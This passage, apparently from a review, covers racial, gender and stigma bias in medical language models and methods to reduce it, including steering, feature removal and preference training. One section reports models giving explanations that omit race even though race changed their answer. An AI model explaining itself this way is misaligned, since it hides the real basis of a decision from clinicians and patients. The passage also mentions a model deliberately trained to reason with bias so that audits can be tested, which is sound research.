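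The researchers then replaced up to 21 neutral words, phrases or sentences in each case with stigmatising ones. Seven expressed doubt about the patient's account, seven blamed the patient, and seven insulted or stereotyped them. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it, and a patient with 8 to 10 pain crises a year became "narcotic dependent". The researchers did not change vital signs or test results.

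Each version appeared with 128 combinations of details such as name, age, gender and race. The model chose one of four care plans, which scored 0 for the least care, 50 for either of two intermediate plans and 100 for the most care. In the fibromyalgia case, the fullest plan offered both a drug and help with forms for adjustments at work.

A single stigmatising sentence was enough to change the models' decisions significantly, and more such sentences generally led to less care. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The models reduced care most for fibromyalgia patients, perhaps because no blood test or scan confirms the illness, which leaves little evidence except the patient's account. On a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes to a patient, all nine models gave answers showing less respect and sympathy when the notes were stigmatising.

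The wording of the notes affected decisions far more than patients' race, gender or other identity details. An audit that changed only patients' identities would therefore have missed most of the problem. Huang and colleagues cite evidence of racial bias in how clinicians record patients' credibility. If clinicians express more doubt about Black patients, a model could give those patients less care even when the note doesn't mention race.

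Some of the effect may be reasonable, because the substitutions sometimes changed the facts slightly. One neutral note said that a patient "sometimes" needed more of the opioid oxycodone than prescribed, while the stigmatising version said he "frequently" overused it. A higher score also doesn't always mean better care, since it can mean a stronger opioid or an extra scan. These objections are weaker for words such as "insists", which add doubt but no medical information.

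Having a model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment worked less well than giving it the original note and a higher reasoning setting. The researchers tested this on the most biased model for each condition. They gave it definitions of the three kinds of stigmatising language and told it to keep all the facts.

Huang and colleagues think that the models fail to recognise much of the stigmatising language that influences them. Any such phrase that the model misses would stay in the rewritten note and influence the decision again. Counting the phrases left in the rewritten notes would test this explanation. The neutral originals show that a perfect rewrite would remove the effect, so a better rewriter might still succeed. The researchers did not use a separate model to rewrite the notes because they considered that impractical for most hospitals.

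### Reasoning step by step

Step-by-step reasoning was the least successful remedy in *EQUITRIAGE*. It lowered agreement with human triage in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. In DeepSeek, flips became so much more common that the net gap against women nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points, even though the ratio of changes against women to changes against men improved from 2.15 to 1.35.

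Gemini's flip rate stayed the same because the model put 93% of patients at level 1, the level for people who need resuscitation, which left its ratings little room to change. The researchers think that when a model lists risk factors one by one, each looks like a reason for greater urgency. A software error could also explain such an extreme result, for example if a program read the "1" at the start of the first numbered step as the rating. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

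Huang and colleagues had more success with reasoning. In the most biased model for each condition, a higher reasoning setting reduced the loss of care caused by stigmatising language, but notes with more stigmatising phrases still led to less care. In the cirrhosis case, which they tested with Gemini, the benefit almost disappeared for notes with the most stigmatising phrases. Reasoning probably helps by bringing the model back to the vital signs and test results, but if most of the note presents the patient as unreliable, the reasoning can build on that too.

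The two studies used the term "chain-of-thought reasoning" for different things. *EQUITRIAGE* asked models that were not running in a reasoning mode to write out four steps. Huang and colleagues raised the level of built-in reasoning, which developers train into a model. A model with this training may weigh evidence better than one that is only told to write down its thoughts.

The way the studies scored answers may matter just as much. If reasoning makes models list more grounds for concern, it leads them to recommend more care. On Huang and colleagues' scale the fullest plan gets the highest score, so this tendency partly offsets the effect of the stigmatising language. In triage the same tendency does harm, because urgency levels are useful only if they separate the sickest patients from the rest. The studies also measured bias differently. Huang and colleagues averaged scores over many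 versions of a case, so random changes largely cancelled out, whereas a flip rate counts every random change.

The later pain audit by Young and Matthews supports the idea that built-in reasoning is less disruptive than prompted steps. It compared the same models with reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pain scores by 0.35 to 0.38 points across patients, and the model offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. The differences between groups barely changed. Only one change remained significant after correction, in DeepSeek's pain scores for Black men relative to white men when names signalled race. Scores for several other groups moved in the same direction, so a shift in the answers about white men may have caused it. But the audit had found little bias to begin with, so it could not show whether reasoning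 removes large biases.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning also failed to reduce bias in the pronoun test by Sivakumar and colleagues. Llama 3 8B's average bias rose from 27.8% with a plain question to 34.4% with step-by-step reasoning, although the paper describes the step-by-step answers as fairer. Testing prompted and built-in reasoning on the same patient cases, with repeated runs to measure random variation, would show whether studies disagree because of the kind of reasoning or the kind of task.

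## Debiasing by changing the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can change the model itself, rather than adding an instruction or hiding a patient's identity. They can find the part that responds to race or gender and weaken it, or train the model further so that identity affects its answers less. Both approaches have reduced bias in small models, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other tasks, wordings or groups. Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

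### Finding race inside a model

As a language model reads a note, it represents each fragment of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning because it helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that makes these lists easier to interpret. Researchers train it to reconstruct each list from a set of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name each feature based on the passages in which it is most active.

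A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict a known fact, such as the patient's recorded race. If its predictions beat chance, the activations contain information about race, but the model may not use that information in its answers.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied both tools to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They first had to relabel many features, because the public labels came from ordinary text. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance, for example, responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

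They then trained a probe on discharge summaries of Black and white adults, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In both models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black was one for references to African Americans. On its own, this feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. The AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active in a randomly chosen Black patient's note than in a randomly chosen white patient's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

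Explicit mentions of race, though rare, could explain much of this result. If a tenth of the patients were Black and every mention concerned one of them, 43% of Black patients' notes would mention race. A feature that responded only to these mentions would then score about 0.72. Testing the feature only on notes that don't mention race would show how much else it detects.

Ahsan and Wallace found that some of the passages that activated it most mentioned conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others mentioned cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from another company, had similar associations.

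### Turning the feature up

To find out whether the feature affects a model's answers, the researchers raised it artificially, which is a form of steering. They took 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked each model whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. While the model worked on the answer, they set

new value = old value + α × strongest activation of any feature

where α controls the strength of the steering, and rebuilt the model's activations from the new value.

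The share of patients whom the smaller model called at risk rose by 51 percentage points, and the larger model's share rose by 80 points. Raising a feature for white patients lowered the smaller model's share by only 1 point and raised the larger model's by only 9.

The feature can therefore change a judgement about violence, but these figures greatly overstate what an ordinary mention of race would do. Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other accounts to choose an α that gave a high share of "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, which favours large effects. The feature also responds to prison and cocaine, so raising it may add those associations along with race.

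### Explanations that leave race out

The models also had to explain each answer. The prompt told them to state the patient's race first, and after steering they usually stated the race the researchers had chosen. But none of the explanations contained words such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one case, the smaller model first answered that nothing in the note suggested a risk. After steering, it answered "yes" for the same note and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

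Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful because it omits something that changed the answer. A clinician who read it would have no reason to suspect that race had influenced the answer.

These models gave their answers before explaining them, so the explanations could not have influenced the answers. The test doesn't show whether a model that reasons at length before answering would mention race. Explanations sometimes do reveal that a model used a patient's identity, as GPT-4o's often did when Omar and colleagues asked about its mental health referrals. An explanation that cites identity can therefore expose a bias, but one that doesn't is poor evidence that the answer was fair.

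### Removing the feature

Researchers can also set a feature to zero. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on the task of inventing patients, in which GPT-4 had made nearly every sarcoidosis patient a Black woman. They chose conditions that strongly activated the feature and generated 500 cases of each. For comparison, they also tried instructing the model to avoid demographic details based only on stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

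| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Fibroids of the womb | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In all three tests, removing the feature lowered the share more than the instruction did. The researchers treated a lower share as better and did not compare it with real prevalence, although fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women.

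The next tests were closer to clinical work. The researchers gave the models real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these three conditions, or gave them the Q-Pain cases and asked whether to give pain medication. They wrote either "African-American" or "white" into each text and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no", called logits, from which it calculates probabilities. A gap of 0.2 between Black and white patients multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 1.2, which would move a probability of 50% to 55%.

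Before any correction, race made a significant difference in all five combinations of task and model, with gaps of 0.15 to 0.51. On Q-Pain, the smaller model leaned slightly towards medication for Black patients, while the larger one leaned against it by 0.20.

Removing the race-related features, seven in one model and nine in the other, had no effect in three of the five tests. In the other two, it narrowed the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Removing them from five layers at once worked no better. A one-line instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly narrowed the gap in four tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, so the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients instead.

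### Race has no single location

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes, information about race is scattered across many features and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing enough features to eliminate the bias could also damage the model's medical knowledge.

Earlier work also suggests that race is harder to isolate than gender. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the open model OLMo to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% were women. They then copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into one middle layer as the model wrote. When they at least doubled the copied activations, every invented patient was a man. Changing a single layer this way had a weaker effect on race, and even changing several neighbouring layers gave only partial control.

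A sparse autoencoder can also miss race, so finding no feature for it doesn't show that a model ignores race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of lending, steering showed that race affected a model's credit decisions, but the autoencoders found no feature for race.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied neurons, the individual units within a layer, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used sentences from clinical notes that either stated the patient's race or hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. The neurons they found using explicit mentions of race mostly corresponded to words such as "Asian" or "black", while those they found using hints corresponded more to places, such as Russia, Haiti and Vietnam. The two groups overlapped only partly, so an edit aimed at racial labels could leave much of a model's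 response to a patient's language or birthplace unchanged.

The researchers then asked the models to guess a patient's race from a hint. Llama 3.1 8B called 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing the effect of the neurons linked to explicit labels corrected about 80% of these errors, while reversing those linked to hints had less effect. Stronger edits caused new problems, and at the highest setting, 63% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 named none of the available groups.

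The corrections may be less impressive than they look. The neurons are in the last four layers, close to the model's output, so the edit may only have stopped Llama from writing "Asian". With only three groups to choose from, "white" was then a likely answer. Guessing a patient's race is not a medical decision, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether their edits made diagnosis or treatment fairer.

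### An edit that depended on the prompt's layout

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Google's small Gemma 2B to decide on university admissions and hiring, with only the applicant's name to signal race. They found a combination of activations that tracked race and replaced each applicant's values with the average across races. The bias score fell by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Instructions to be fair had either raised the score or made Gemma reject far more applicants, in some cases all of them.

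The edit for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the researchers presented the same admissions facts as a bulleted list. In that format, Gemma accepted 37% to 44% of each racial group before the edit and only 1% to 5% after it. The bias score still fell, from 9.50 to 3.11, because a model that rejects almost everyone treats the groups almost equally. A hospital that checked only for racial gaps could similarly fail to notice that a triage model rates every patient as urgent.

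### Correcting answers without looking for gender

A newer method avoids the search for race or gender. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases, such as diabetes and gout. They gave it every note twice, once with a prompt for a male patient and once with a prompt for a female patient. The answer changed in 25.1% of notes overall and in 53.5% for high blood pressure.

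Their method tracks whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no" from layer to layer:

- If the lean grows clearly between an early layer and the last one, the method strengthens it.
- If the model leans towards "yes" early on but the lean barely grows, the method pushes towards "no".
- In all other cases, including when the lean changes direction, the method leaves the answer alone.

The new method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers out of roughly 17,000. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected more errors (35.7%) but made 47.5% of the right answers wrong. With the new method, the share of answers that changed with gender fell to 21.5% overall and 38.0% for high blood pressure, but rose by about 3.5 points for two of the diseases. The method also improved accuracy in two other small models and on three other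 sets of medical questions.

Contradictory prompts may have inflated the starting figures. The researchers changed the gender in the prompt but not in the note, so a note containing "she" would contradict a prompt about a man. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that such contradictions can shift a model's ratings considerably. The figures also count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether men or women got worse answers.

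### Training on both versions of a case

Retraining changes the model's weights permanently, so nobody has to correct each answer as the model produces it. The simplest approach is counterfactual data augmentation, in which researchers swap the identity words in the training examples. According to *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes software for this purpose, the one-sided form replaces each original example with the swapped version, and the two-sided form keeps both.

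Suppose a hospital has records for equal numbers of men and women with chest pain, and it rated 60% of the men but only 40% of the women as urgent. If a developer adds a copy of every record with the gender swapped and the rating unchanged, half of the male records and half of the female records are now rated urgent, so the gender word no longer helps the model predict the rating.

Swapping the patient's gender in the records doesn't change the ratings. If nurses underrated the women, the model now learns those mistakes for both genders. Notes about women may also use different wording, which remains after the swap. And a developer has to leave out records in which the patient's sex matters, such as those about pregnancy.

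Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, tried a related method on GPT-4o mini, now an old model. They varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in difficult cases from a medical journal, then trained the model on a balanced selection of these versions. One training set had 1,409 examples that gave only the correct option, and another had 4,044 examples with explanations. Some bias decreased, but new differences appeared between ethnic groups. They also warn that a correct choice can come with a biased explanation, so checking only the chosen option isn't enough.

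### Rewarding the same answer across identities

Preference training can target bias directly. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They used about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA and built a pair of answers for each:

1. A stronger "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's identity.
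2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen race or gender to the question without changing its medical meaning.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. A program scores how close each answer is in meaning to the teacher's answer. The closer one wins.
5. Training makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely.

The last step needs no separate reward model. It minimises this loss:

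loss = −log σ( β × average log-probability of the winner − β × average log-probability of the loser − γ )

The averages are per fragment of text, so a long answer isn't penalized just for its length. β scales the difference between the averages, γ is the margin by which the winner should lead, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 2, γ is 0.5, and the averages are −1.0 for the winner and −1.2 for the loser. The value in brackets is then −0.1 and the loss is 0.74. If training moves the averages to −0.9 and −1.4, the value in brackets rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

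The loss pulls every answer towards the one for a patient with no stated identity, which should make the answers for different groups more alike, although it never compares answers for Black and white patients with each other. The preferred answer isn't always the fairer one. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that both answers may be fair or both unfair, and that one may just be closer in meaning to the teacher's.

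The team tested the models on tasks that were not in the training data: the Q-Pain cases, decisions about scans and referrals, and statements about patients, such as whether someone is exaggerating their pain. For the yes-or-no decisions, they measured the largest gap in probability between any two combinations of race and gender. Before training, the medical model OpenBioLLM had gaps of more than 15 percentage points on six of ten questions about scans, and the largest was 35 points. Training reduced the average gap for every model on both kinds of decision, by varying amounts. Meditron, the other medical model, no longer showed significant differences on Q-Pain. The method worked almost as well when each model served as its own teacher.

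This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over to new tasks, but a smaller gap in probability can also mean that a model has become more certain. A logit gap of 0.5 moves a probability of 50% to 62%, but moves 95% only to about 97%. If training pushed the answers closer to 0% or 100%, the probability gaps would shrink even if identity had the same effect on the logits. Reporting the gaps in both probabilities and logits would show whether this happened.

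The researchers also checked accuracy on 500 questions about medical research abstracts and found no major decrease. With so few questions, they could have missed a drop of one or two percentage points. Answering questions about abstracts is a different skill from treating patients.

### Less bias for one group, more for another

Training against one bias can worsen another. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,847 general questions about gender stereotypes. In one question, parents have to choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say which teacher is good. Without more information about the teachers, the right answer is that nobody can tell.

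The researchers turned each question into two pairs of answers, each containing the right answer and a wrong one. They then trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization, which rewards a model for preferring the right answer over the wrong one more strongly than it did before training. Finally, they tested the models on nine other characteristics, including race, age and sexual orientation.

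Overall accuracy rose for all nine categories in every model. But on questions without enough information to answer, all three models got worse at avoiding stereotypes about physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 8B also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. These losses do not show in overall accuracy because the models improved so much on questions that did contain the answer. Some of Mistral's improvement came from learning to reply in the required format.

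The evidence on physical appearance is strong, since the decline was highly significant in all three models. The evidence on sexual orientation is weaker, because only one model showed a significant decline and Paraschou and colleagues report no correction for their many comparisons. Although none of the questions were medical, a developer who reduces gender bias in a health chatbot should also retest its answers to LGBTQ patients, particularly about vague symptoms, where the audits of dizziness and eating disorders found the largest differences.

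Other researchers build fairness into training more broadly. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness constraints to the reward model and reports less bias in three models on the same general benchmark, without a loss of quality. Such constraints might also help reward models that score African American English too low, but this would need a separate test. *EQPO* (2025) describes a training method for clinical models that aims for similar performance across genders and age groups, which is a different goal from giving the same answer to the same case.

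### Limits in practice

A model that has learned to ignore identity may fail to recommend care that depends on it. Poulain and colleagues treat the answer for a patient with no stated identity as ideal. If the question is about cancer screening and the patient is then described as a trans man, that answer may omit cervical screening. The researchers advise excluding questions for which identity could justify a different answer. But then the model is trained only on examples in which identity is irrelevant, and it may learn to ignore identity everywhere. Adding training pairs in which the preferred answer takes identity into account would reduce this risk. An audit would then have to check that the answer changes correctly when identity is relevant and stays the same when it isn't.

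The medical training studies also relied on stated identities and did not test whether the fix works when a patient's name, dialect or country of birth is the only cue. Hofmann and colleagues found hidden prejudice against African American English in preference-trained chatbots, which is a reason to doubt that the fix would work in such cases.

A hospital with the staff and computers can download an open model and edit or retrain it, but it can't read or edit the activations of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Some companies let customers train a closed model further through an online service, which is how Benkirane and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini. The hospital still can't inspect the trained model's internals, and it depends on the company to keep that version available.

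Each new version of a model also needs its own fix. The features and neurons that researchers find in one model don't correspond to those in its successor, so they have to search again. Retraining can start from the same examples, but its side effects may differ, and retraining can even create the bias it is meant to remove. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used the same kind of preference training to deliberately give Llama 3.1 8B biased clinical reasoning, by marking the biased answer as the preferred one. A hospital could check whether its audit detects the known bias in such a model before relying on a null result for a new version of its own model.
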